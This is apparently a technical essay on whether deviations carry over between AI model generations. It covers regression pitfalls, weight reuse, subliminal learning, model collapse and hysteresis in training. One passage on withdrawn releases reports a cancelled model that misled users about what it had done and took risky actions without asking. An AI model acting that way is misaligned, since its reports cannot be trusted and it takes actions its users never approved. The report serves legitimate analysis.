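A common way to look for a restoring force is to check whether high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The analyst regresses the change, d(n+1) − d(n), on the present value d(n) and takes a negative slope as evidence of a pull towards the average. The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the second, so here it is

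[Cov(d(n+1), d(n)) − Var(d(n))] / Var(d(n)) = φ − 1

Independent draws have φ = 0, so their slope is −1. This is the steepest slope that a simple return to trend can give, even though independent draws have no dynamics.

Successive rolls of a die can look like recovery towards the average, although nothing pulls them there. The average roll is 3.5, so the next roll is on average 2.5 lower after a 6 and 2.5 higher after a 1. Plotting the average change against the current roll gives a line with a slope of −1.

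Economists use a version of this regression, the Dickey–Fuller test, to determine whether a series returns to its average or wanders without limit. Wandering would give a slope of 0, so a slope of −1 is a good reason to reject it. But a slope of −1 is not evidence of a restoring force. To show that there is a force, the analyst also has to reject −1. A slope between −1 and 0 indicates a gradual return to trend, and a slope below −1 means that successive deviations tend to alternate in sign, as they would if developers overcorrected. The same check applies to data from running agents, where a slope near −1 can also be mistaken for self-correction.

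Measurement error also pushes the slope towards −1. If random error in test scores contributes as much variance as real differences between models, the estimate of φ falls by half. A true φ of 0.9 then appears as 0.45, so a process that loses only a tenth of each deviation per step seems to lose more than half.

Short series make φ harder to estimate. The standard error of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/N) for N generations, which is 0.32 when φ is 0 and N is 10. Estimating the average from the same few points also lowers the estimate of φ by about (1 + 3φ)/N, so a true φ of 0.9 would be estimated at around 0.5 over ten generations. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 when φ is near 0 takes about a hundred generations, or fifty years at one model every six months.

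### How far "from scratch" is true

Not every model starts from scratch, so this does not settle the matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, has documented a line of models that descend from DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning models R1 and R1-Zero on top of V3's base model, the version that exists after the main training on text and before training as an assistant. DeepSeek states in its notes on V3.1 that this model's base also came from the original V3 checkpoint, with another 839 billion tokens of training on long documents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the next release started from the last version of V3.1 and was trained on a further 946 billion tokens while DeepSeek switched it to an attention mechanism that needs less computation. Attention is the part of the network that relates each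 token to earlier ones.

V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 thus literally share an ancestor. If V3's original training left it weak at some skill, the later models began with that weakness and may have kept it. DeepSeek gave an experimental version of V3.2 the same post-training as its predecessor, so the two differed mainly in the attention mechanism. Their ratings were close in a public arena where users vote between answers, which gives some idea of how much can persist. A high φ would produce a similar result, but this comparison does not measure φ because neither model had undergone a known disturbance.

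V4 probably ended the line of models trained from the same weights. *DeepSeek-V3.1* and its relatives have 671 billion parameters. The two V4 models described in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters and a different architecture, so they could not have been made by simply continuing to train the old weights.

A developer's φ may therefore be high between models that share a base and much lower when the base changes. Pooling the two kinds of transition can produce a false early warning. Suppose φ is 0.9 within a base and 0 between bases, with the same spread of deviations throughout. If a developer releases two models per base, half of all transitions stay within a base, and the overall autocorrelation is 0.45. If it later releases ten per base, nine tenths of transitions do, and the autocorrelation is 0.81. An analyst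 would see a steep rise towards 1, but only because the developer reused its weights more often.

Reuse is also common outside large companies. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 of the models on one public leaderboard came from 211 base models. Treating each of the 770 as a separate training run would greatly overstate the number of independent cases.

A model can also acquire traits from a teacher model through distillation, in which it learns from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. For V3.2, DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3.2 base into separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, and had them write training data for the final model. Models trained on that data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further training closed the gap. A successor trained from new random weights could acquire its predecessor's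 strengths and mistakes in the same way. It can also learn from earlier models' output on the web pages in its training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation passes on what the text visibly contains. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that it can also pass on traits the text does not mention, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, has it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discards any answer containing anything else. A student model then trains on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

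Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation relies on both starting with the same weights. Suppose a small change Δ in the weights gave the teacher its trait. To first order, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ, where J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step to match the teacher moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this movement with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the training data is about. If the student started with different random weights, the same Δ need not give it the trait, and the argument fails.

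These experiments measure carry-over almost directly. The experimenter disturbs one teacher model and compares its student with the student of an undisturbed teacher. Because both students had the same chance to drift back to normal, regression to the average cancels out.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, including versions that shared initial weights, training data order, both or neither. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

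| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

For a teacher that names the animal almost every time, the medians in the first and fourth rows would correspond to φ values of about 0.35 and 0.01 for this one trait. Both values overstate φ because they exclude the students that did not beat every control.

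In other experiments, the effect was also much weaker between different base models, and in some it disappeared. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The student with the same Qwen base named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo model, Qwen named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1%.

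*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. In its account, a teacher writing numbers behaves almost like a random network, so only a student with the same internal structure can recover the trait from the pattern. The results of Tang and colleagues conflict with this as a strict rule, but the steep drop in their table is consistent with it.

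*Beyond Owls* (2026) is more relevant to capability than work on favourite animals because it tested a skill. A Qwen teacher trained to count letters in words answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model learned from the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. When only the attention weights were trained, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

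The channel is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and found that the effect vanished if the add-on was too small or too large, or if they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the opening instructions matched those in training, but in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer does not require LoRA.

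A teacher may pass a preference to an unrelated student more easily when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer may have been direct, since the training signal included the probability the teacher gave each animal name. In a related test between two sizes of Pythia, removing the animal names from the training signal eliminated almost all of the transfer from the smaller model to the larger.

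Hidden transfer is therefore a minor source of carry-over for a successor with new random weights. Reused weights and openly taught skills can matter far more.

### Developers with a lasting advantage

Successive deviations can also be correlated when models inherit nothing from each other, because some developers are better than others year after year. Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. If an analyst leaves the developer out of the prediction, every Microsoft model appears above trend, and each seems to have inherited its success from the one before.

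The size of this illusion depends on how much of the variation comes from differences between developers. Suppose each model is an independent draw around its developer's fixed level. The correlation between two models from the same developer is then the developers' share of the variance that compute and date leave unexplained. Mertens and colleagues attributed 14–18% of all variation to developers and 36–47% to individual models, which gives a correlation of a little under 0.3 even though the true φ would be 0. This estimate is rough because their method also divides up variation that several causes share.

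Comparing models more than one generation apart helps to distinguish carryover between generations from a lasting advantage. If φ is 0.28 and there is no lasting advantage, the correlation falls from 0.28 between neighbouring generations to 0.08 at two generations apart and 0.02 at three. If the correlation instead comes entirely from a lasting advantage, it stays at 0.28 however far apart the models are.

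Subtracting each developer's average, the obvious remedy, overcorrects when there are few models. If one of five independent deviations is above their shared average, the other four must average below it. After the subtraction, the correlation between any two of the five is −1/4, so the usual test gives a slope of −1.25 and the developer appears to overcorrect its mistakes.

Errors in the trend can also look like inheritance. Mertens and colleagues divided 30 months into three release periods. If methods improved steadily within a period, models from its last months would all look better than expected, and neighbouring releases would deviate from the trend by similar amounts. Their overall results changed little when they used quarters instead. This supports their estimates of the shares, but it is weaker support for a correlation between neighbouring releases, which is more sensitive to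 timing. For large proprietary models, they also had to rely on outside estimates of training data and size. If those estimates consistently overstated one company's compute, all of that company's models would look inefficient.

Their regression has no term for a developer's previous model, so it does not estimate φ. They note that the part it assigns to individual models would include innovations that come and go within a company. Anyone trying to estimate φ from public data would have to examine that part, after separating models that share a base.

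### What followed withdrawn releases

Occasionally a developer withdraws a model or cancels its release. This looks like a natural experiment, in which something went wrong with one generation and outsiders can watch the next. Three recent cases show why it is hard to learn much from them. (A pause in training is a different kind of disturbance, because it affects the development process before it affects any particular model.)

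In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and within days restored the previous version. The rollback did not test carry-over, because OpenAI reloaded the old weights instead of training a successor. Reloading saved weights restores a model's earlier behaviour completely, whatever the value of φ.

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, then dropped it. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that the next top model, Gemini 4 Argon, was larger than the earlier Pro models. In the meantime, Google reorganised its AI laboratory, its chief executive stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini work left. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite index from Artificial Analysis.

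That could be a quick recovery from a failed generation. But Gemini 3.5 Pro has no score, so we can't calculate d(n) or φ, and the model may not have been below trend at all. Engadget infers that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4. Even with a score, the larger model and the new management would make it hard to tell what produced the improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is better documented. The company had planned to release it in October 2026, soon after a run of other releases described in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on with risky actions without asking. Its deviation might therefore be positive for capability and negative for honesty, and each could have its own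 φ.

OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models and is investigating the cause of the problems. Reusing the base model makes later models more likely to inherit the problems, which the investigation is meant to prevent. If a later model behaves well, outsiders will not know whether the problems faded on their own or OpenAI removed them. Engadget's comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but gives only its position on the composite index and its rate of made-up answers, neither of which measures whether it oversteps its instructions.

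All three cases are also subject to selection bias, because developers withdraw models when something is wrong with them. Suppose deviations are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a developer shelves every model more than 10 points below trend. The average shelved model is about 15 points below trend, and the average model after it is on trend. Observers would see an average recovery of about 15 points, even though no deviation carried over and no restoring force acted. If the shelved models never appear in the public record, the variance of the remaining deviations is 37% lower than the true variance, so a developer that tightened its standards could hide a growing spread.

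A clean test would disturb a randomly chosen group of models and leave the others alone. The experimenter would then train a successor to each model under the same budget and procedure, and estimate φ by dividing the gap between the two groups of successors by the gap between the original groups. If the initial gap were 10 points and the successors' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, ten models in each group would give a standard error of about 0.22 for φ, and forty in each would give about 0.11. Training that many models is affordable only if they are small.

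## Checking for memory when models train on their predecessors' output

When a new model trains partly on a predecessor's text or images, it can pick up errors visible in that data, and the carry-over coefficient φ is above zero even without hidden traits. This is the clearest case of real dynamics across models that share no weights. Most research on it concerns model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare kinds of content and then most of their variety.

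### How the share of real data sets the recovery rate

Suppose each model learns a single number, the mean of its training data, and the true mean is zero. Model n has learned the mean m(n). A share α of the next model's data is real and the rest comes from model n, so the next model learns

m(n+1) = (1 − α) m(n) + e(n+1)

where e is sampling error. This is the equation for successive generations again, with φ = 1 − α. If each training set has N items and the items have a variance of 1, e has a variance of about 1/N.

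| Real share α | Carry-over φ | Generations for a deviation to halve | Variance of the learned mean, in units of 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | never halves | grows without limit |

This system has no fold, although recovery slows and autocorrelation and variance rise as α falls, as they do before a fold. For any α above zero, the only resting point is the true mean, and it is stable. At α = 0 every value is a resting point, so the learned mean wanders. Because α cannot go below zero, there is no other state for the chain to jump to. If real data are added again, the deviation shrinks at the rate in the table, however large it has become.

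A small error that always points in the same direction makes the chain look more fragile. If each generation adds a bias b, the chain settles at b/α instead of zero. A bias of 0.01 produces a lasting error of 0.02 when half the data is real, 0.1 when a tenth is real, and 1 when a hundredth is real. On a graph, this could look like a collapse below some critical share, but the curve is smooth and the chain follows it back when the share of real data rises again. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar drift in a more realistic setting, using diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps. It shows that one of their four sources of error is enough to push the chain progressively away from the real data, even with fresh real data in every generation.

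### Why variety disappears

Now suppose each model also learns how widely its data vary, by fitting a bell curve to N samples from its predecessor, with no real data. The estimated variance is correct on average, but in any one generation it is slightly too high or too low, and the next model starts from that estimate. After many generations, the original variance has been multiplied by many random factors that average 1. The product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1 but multiply to 0.75. With 10 samples per generation, the typical variance halves about every 6 generations, and with 100 samples it halves about every 68.

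Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance in this example goes to zero with probability 1 for any fixed sample size. They also showed that rare items disappear. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a model's output and the next training set has a thousand words, the word has a 37% chance of being missing from that set. Without real data, a missing word can never come back, so the chain eventually repeats a single item forever.

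With any fixed share of real data, a lost word can re-enter the training set, so its loss is no longer permanent. Real data also pull the variance back toward its true value. If the mean is correct, a deviation in the variance shrinks on average to 1 − α of its size each generation, just as a deviation in the mean does.

### A stability theorem for more general models

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, worked out a condition under which retraining is stable for a broad class of models. Each generation trains on the original real data plus k synthetic items for every real one, so the real share is 1/(1 + k). Retraining is stable if

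k(1 + Lε/c) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model of that type. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones, and L limits how much this sharpness can differ between data points. (Bertrand and colleagues write λ for k and α for c, which have other meanings here.) When the condition holds, each round shrinks a small deviation in the weights to at most this fraction of its size:

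k(c + εL) / [c − k(c + εL)]

If the best model matches the data exactly, ε is zero, and the condition requires more than two thirds of the data to be real. With three quarters real, k is 1/3 and the theorem guarantees that each round at least halves a deviation. But when the model can match the data exactly, a direct calculation shows that the fraction of a deviation left after each round is k/(1 + k), which is the 1 − α of the simple example, or one quarter here. This fraction is below 1 for any amount of real data, so the two-thirds threshold is only a limit of the proof in this case, and a chain does not tip when its share of real data falls below two thirds.

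The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a starting model already close to the best one. It also assumes that each round continues from the previous weights, so it does not directly cover training from scratch. Bertrand and colleagues proved a second version for finite samples, in which the chain stays near the best model without settling exactly on it. They note that their condition is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

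They also proved that, with unlimited samples, the best model remains a resting point for every value of k. At a fold, the resting point vanishes, so if too much synthetic data did make the best model unstable in this setting, it would have to be through another kind of bifurcation.

In their experiments, one diffusion model stayed stable on 50,000 small images at every mixture they tried, up to equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On 70,000 images of faces, it was stable only with less than about half as much synthetic data as real. With synthetic data alone, quality kept getting worse. They did not restore the real data to see whether a degraded chain would recover at the same mixture.

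### Replacing the data or keeping it

In the best-known experiment on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They gave it passages of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation on its output. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model divides its prediction among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34.

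Later generations did worse when no original data was kept. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either a rise or a range. The damage was minor when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data. In one example of the degradation, a ninth-generation model given a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

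Every generation in this experiment started from a model that had already learned from real text, and real passages prompted all the synthetic text. Both features probably held the chain back from collapse. Training length also confounds the comparison with the 10% condition, because those models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, did start each generation from new random weights. They also questioned the assumption that synthetic data replace the real data, since old text usually stays on the internet when new text appears. They trained small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here only means original. In one version of the experiment, they replaced the previous training set with each model's output, and in the other they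 added the output to all the earlier data. The table gives the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out original stories.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
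| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation, the loss of the GPT-2 model trained on replaced data had reached 2.91. Accumulating data gave later models more to train on, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also replaced the data with a purely synthetic set that grew at the same pace. The loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, so the extra data helped but did not stop performance from declining.

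The simple example shows why accumulating data limits the error. The first model learns a mean of e₁, the sampling error in the original data. The second model trains on the original data and an equal amount of the first model's output, which has a mean of e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is the new sampling error. It therefore learns e₁ + e₂/2, and the third model learns e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression. The expected squared error of the nth model is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each model's output replaces the earlier data instead, this error grows in proportion to n, without limit.

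The error stays bounded even though no restoring force acts on the chain. The first error, e₁, remains at full size in every later model, and later errors matter less only because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Across many repeated runs of this example, the correlation between one model and the next rises from 0.89 at the start to 0.99 by the fifth model. An analyst could easily mistake this rise for critical slowing down, although the chain is becoming harder to move.

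Accumulation worked better in some settings than in others. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with an image model trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses faded from the generated images. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

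Part of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that keeps growing, while others use it for any lasting loss compared with training on real data. A chain that settles at 1.64 times its original error has collapsed only by the second definition. Neither definition requires a second stable state.

### When real and synthetic data both keep arriving

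People keep writing, so a more realistic setup adds new real data as well as new synthetic data in every generation. Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analysed this case in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, with all past data kept and a fixed share α of each new batch real. They proved that over t generations the error shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−α) and t^(−p), apart from a logarithmic factor when α = p. The exponent p describes how fast the same model would learn from clean data.

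To see where the first of these rates comes from, suppose the corpus already holds t batches and its mean deviates by m. The next batch deviates by (1 − α)m on average, so adding it multiplies the overall deviation by

1 − α/(t + 1)

If a quarter of each batch is real data, the fraction of the error that carries over to the next generation is 0.95 when the corpus already holds 4 batches and 0.99 when it holds 24. Old errors fade more and more slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the training data. If the error shrinks as t^(−0.25), halving it after t generations takes another 15t generations.

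Here φ rises towards 1 only because the corpus is getting older. The share of real data stays constant, and no threshold is near. At α = p, the factor that limits the speed of learning changes. Wang and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the chain approaches the real data on both sides of it. If the real data have a fixed bias, the chain converges on the biased version.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI-generated text is in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for errors in AI-text detection. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the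 previous two years. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

If that 24% were the synthetic share in the simple example, φ would be 0.24, and about three quarters of any deviation would disappear in one generation. With a new generation every six months, the share would change by only about 4 percentage points per generation, which is slow compared with the recovery. But these figures count pages rather than words, and include pages that people wrote and AI only edited. Developers filter web pages before training and deliberately add synthetic data, so the share in a given training set could be much higher or lower. The AI text on the web also comes from many developers' models, so a model's own predecessor wrote only some of it.

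Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the next model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones falls by two thirds each generation, even with no real data, so the checker acts as a restoring force. If the checker accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, wrong answers would come to dominate. In this simplified example, each case has only one stable state, so there is no hysteresis.

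*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that earlier studies prevented degradation with fresh real data or a checker that selects the synthetic data, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that biased selection speeds up collapse.

### Has anyone found a second stable state?

Chains of models that train on their predecessors' output meet the first three requirements for early warning of a fold. The state variable is the content that passes from model to model, the control parameter is the share of real data, and the restoring force weakens as that share falls. The other two requirements are a second stable state and different thresholds for collapse and recovery, which the simple example does not have on its own.

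Research on human language suggests that the missing element might be learning from several teachers. *The proper treatment of language acquisition and change in a population setting* (Niyogi and Berwick, 2009) compares two models of how languages pass from one generation to the next. If each learner has a single teacher, the dynamics are linear and sudden shifts cannot occur. Allowing several teachers makes the dynamics nonlinear, which can produce bifurcations and more than one stable state.

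The way a model generates text can also make the dynamics nonlinear. Developers sometimes lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model has two ways of phrasing something and has learned to use the first with probability p. If the first phrasing makes up a share q of real text, the next model learns

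p(n+1) = αq + (1 − α) p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

With α = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the chain settles with the first phrasing at either 11% or 89%, depending on where it started. If the first phrasing slowly became more common in real text, a chain in the lower state would stay there until q reached 88%, then jump to the upper state. It would jump back only after q fell to 12%. The chain has a fold with hysteresis even though its models share no weights. When more than half the data is real, only one stable state remains. The example is only a calculation for a learner that copies its data perfectly, but it shows that training from scratch does not rule out a fold.

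*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), a preprint on small language models, comes closest to a recovery experiment. Zhang took the models at generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 of one degrading chain and trained each on data that included some real text. With 10% real data and 1,600 training steps, all four reached a perplexity between 37 and 41. With 0.5% real data and 400 steps, they reached 64, 57, 92 and 124, respectively.

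Zhang interprets the later models' weaker recovery as a progressive loss of recoverability. A second stable state could explain this pattern, but there may be only one, with the later models starting further from it and running out of training steps before they reached it. The results with 10% real data favour the single-state explanation. This evidence is weak because the test used only one chain and changed the amount of training along with the share of real data.

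In a second experiment, Zhang retrained GPT-2 for ten generations. Without real data, perplexity improved from 31 to 23 by the second generation, although the variety in the model's predictions was already falling, and then climbed to 208 by the tenth. With 10% real data, perplexity rose to 34 by the third generation and then fell back to 30. In five runs on children's stories, Zhang found that a similar loss of variety preceded a lasting jump in perplexity by a median of two generations. Tracking variety may give a useful warning, but it does not measure slower recovery.

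Shumailov and colleagues describe the defects from model collapse as irreversible. That is correct for a chain of models with no access to real data, because it cannot recreate what it has lost. The chain could recover if real data returned. A developer who kept a clean copy of the original data could train the next model on that alone, from new random weights, and the old errors would be gone in one generation.

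Nobody seems to have tested whether collapse and recovery happen at different shares of real data. An experimenter could lower the share in steps until a chain of models degraded, then raise it through the same steps, starting every model from new random weights. At each share, a second chain started from degraded data would show whether both chains reach the same state.

The experimenter would have to wait long enough at each step for the chain to settle. In the simple example, removing 95% of a deviation takes about 28 generations when a tenth of the data is real and about 58 when a twentieth is. The experiments of Zhang and of Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran for about ten generations. If a sweep spent only ten generations at each step, the chain would lag on the way down and on the way up, and the two curves would form a loop that looks like hysteresis even with only one stable state.

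## Testing for two stable states and hysteresis in training

Comparing successive models trained from scratch can miss a fold that exists within each training run, so researchers have to look for it during training. Like the yeast experimenters, they can start from many different states under the same conditions. Small networks are easier to work with than yeast because researchers can copy them, restart them and reverse any change in conditions.

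The test requires a control parameter that acts at every training step, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights or the share of one kind of text in the data. At each setting, the researcher trains many networks that differ only in their seed and checks whether the results fall into separate groups. The researcher then runs two sweeps, each going up through the settings and back down. In the first sweep, each network starts from the final weights of the one before. In the second, each starts from new random weights. If training has two stable states, networks in the first sweep should switch between them at different settings on the way up and on the way down, while networks in the second should give the same results in both directions.

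If one network in ten ends up in the rarer group, training with thirty seeds gives a 96% chance of finding at least one such network. Estimating the group's share of networks to within a standard error of 5 percentage points can take a hundred seeds.

Training compute does not suit this test, although it is often the control parameter in claims about AI tipping points. A researcher can train a network for longer but cannot undo its earlier training steps, so a sweep that carries the weights from one setting to the next can never lower the compute.

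### A fold in a network with one weight

A network with one input, one output and three layers that all multiply by the same weight w is enough to produce a fold. Given an input of 1, it outputs w³. If the correct output is 1, training minimises

L(w) = ½(1 − w³)² + (3β/2)w²

The first term is the error. The second is L2 regularization, also known as weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero with strength β. Sharing one weight between the layers loses little, because three separate weights would have equal sizes at every resting point anyway. Training moves w downhill on this loss:

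dw/dt = 3w(w − w⁴ − β)

One resting point is w = 0, where the network has learned nothing. The others satisfy β = w − w⁴. As w goes from 0 to 1, the right side rises from 0 to a peak of 0.472 at w = 0.63, then falls back to 0. Any β between 0 and 0.472 therefore gives two nonzero resting points, a stable upper one and an unstable lower one. They merge and vanish in a fold at β ≈ 0.472.

| β | Learned state | Unstable state | Recovery rate of learned state | Recovery rate of zero state |
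|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.41 |
| 0.48 | none | none | – | 1.44 |

At β = 0.3, a network that starts with w below 0.31 falls to 0, and one that starts above it reaches 0.87. The zero state is stable at every positive β because, near zero, w³ is so small that changing w hardly affects the error, and the penalty pushes w back to 0.

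Physicists call this kind of change a first-order phase transition, but they usually place it at the β where the two stable states have the same loss, which is 0.397 here. A network in the learned state stays there until the fold at 0.472, even though the zero state has the lower loss once β passes 0.397. The recovery rate at 0.397 is still 2.4, so a "critical" value of β in the physics literature need not be a point where recovery stops.

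### Carrying the weights forward or starting again

Suppose a researcher starts with a trained network at β = 0.1 and raises β in small steps, carrying the weights forward. The network stays in the learned state as w falls to 0.63, then drops to zero just above β = 0.472. When the researcher lowers β again, the network stays at zero because zero is still stable, and only noise can bring the skill back. For small β the unstable state lies at about w = β, so at β = 0.05 a random increase in w of a little over 0.05 restarts learning.

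If every network instead starts afresh at w = 0.4, it learns whenever the unstable state lies below 0.4, which happens when β is below 0.374. If the starting weights are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, some networks learn and others fail at each β.

| Starting weight | β rising | β falling |
|---|---|---|
| Carried from the previous network | Skill disappears at 0.472 | Skill returns only near 0 |
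| Always 0.4 | Skill disappears at 0.374 | Skill returns at 0.374 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | Share that learns falls from nearly 100% to 37%, then drops to zero at 0.472 | The same values in reverse |

The last two rows cover developers who train every model from new random weights. Their models would show no hysteresis, even though two stable states exist throughout the range from 0 to 0.472. So if successive models gain and lose a skill at the same setting, that is no evidence against a fold in training.

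Developers who keep training the same weights are closer to the first row. The DeepSeek models descended from V3 could in principle have kept a skill that a model trained from new random weights would no longer acquire under the same conditions.

### Why the number of layers matters

With two layers instead of three, the loss is ½(1 − w²)² + βw², and the learned state satisfies w² = 1 − β. As β rises, w shrinks smoothly from 1 to 0.32 at β = 0.9 and reaches zero at β = 1. The mirror-image solution at −w gives the same output. If the sweep is slow enough, weights carried from one β to the next retrace this curve as β falls. The recovery rate of the learned state is 4(1 − β), which also falls to zero at β = 1, so this network shows critical slowing down without hysteresis. With one layer, w equals 1/(1 + β) and the recovery rate is 1 + β, so the network shows neither hysteresis nor critical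 slowing down.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved this pattern for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Ordinary linear regression has no phase transition. Networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) have a continuous transition, and those with two or more have an abrupt one. The three-layer example above has two hidden layers.

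Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the theory to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. Such networks lose or gain one feature at a time, where a feature is a direction in the data along which inputs predict outputs. Replacing the target of 1 in the three-layer example with a feature of strength s moves the fold to β = 0.472 s^(4/3). A single network can therefore have several folds, and it loses its weakest features first as β rises. For the strengths in their illustration, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.95, the features would vanish at β ≈ 0.09, 0.21 and 0.44. Their numerical evidence suggests that some of this also holds for nonlinear networks.

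Physicists found hysteresis in theories of learning much earlier. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) reviews a calculation by Seung and colleagues for a very large one-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The network learns a rule from examples supplied by another network of the same kind. The control parameter combines the number of examples with the noise in training. Below 1.69, a state of poor performance is favoured. Between 1.69 and 2.08, perfect performance is favoured, but a network in the poor state can remain there. Above 2.08, the poor state no longer exists. The perfect state is stable at every value, so a network that had learned the rule would keep it even if the examples then became scarcer, unless noise dislodged it.

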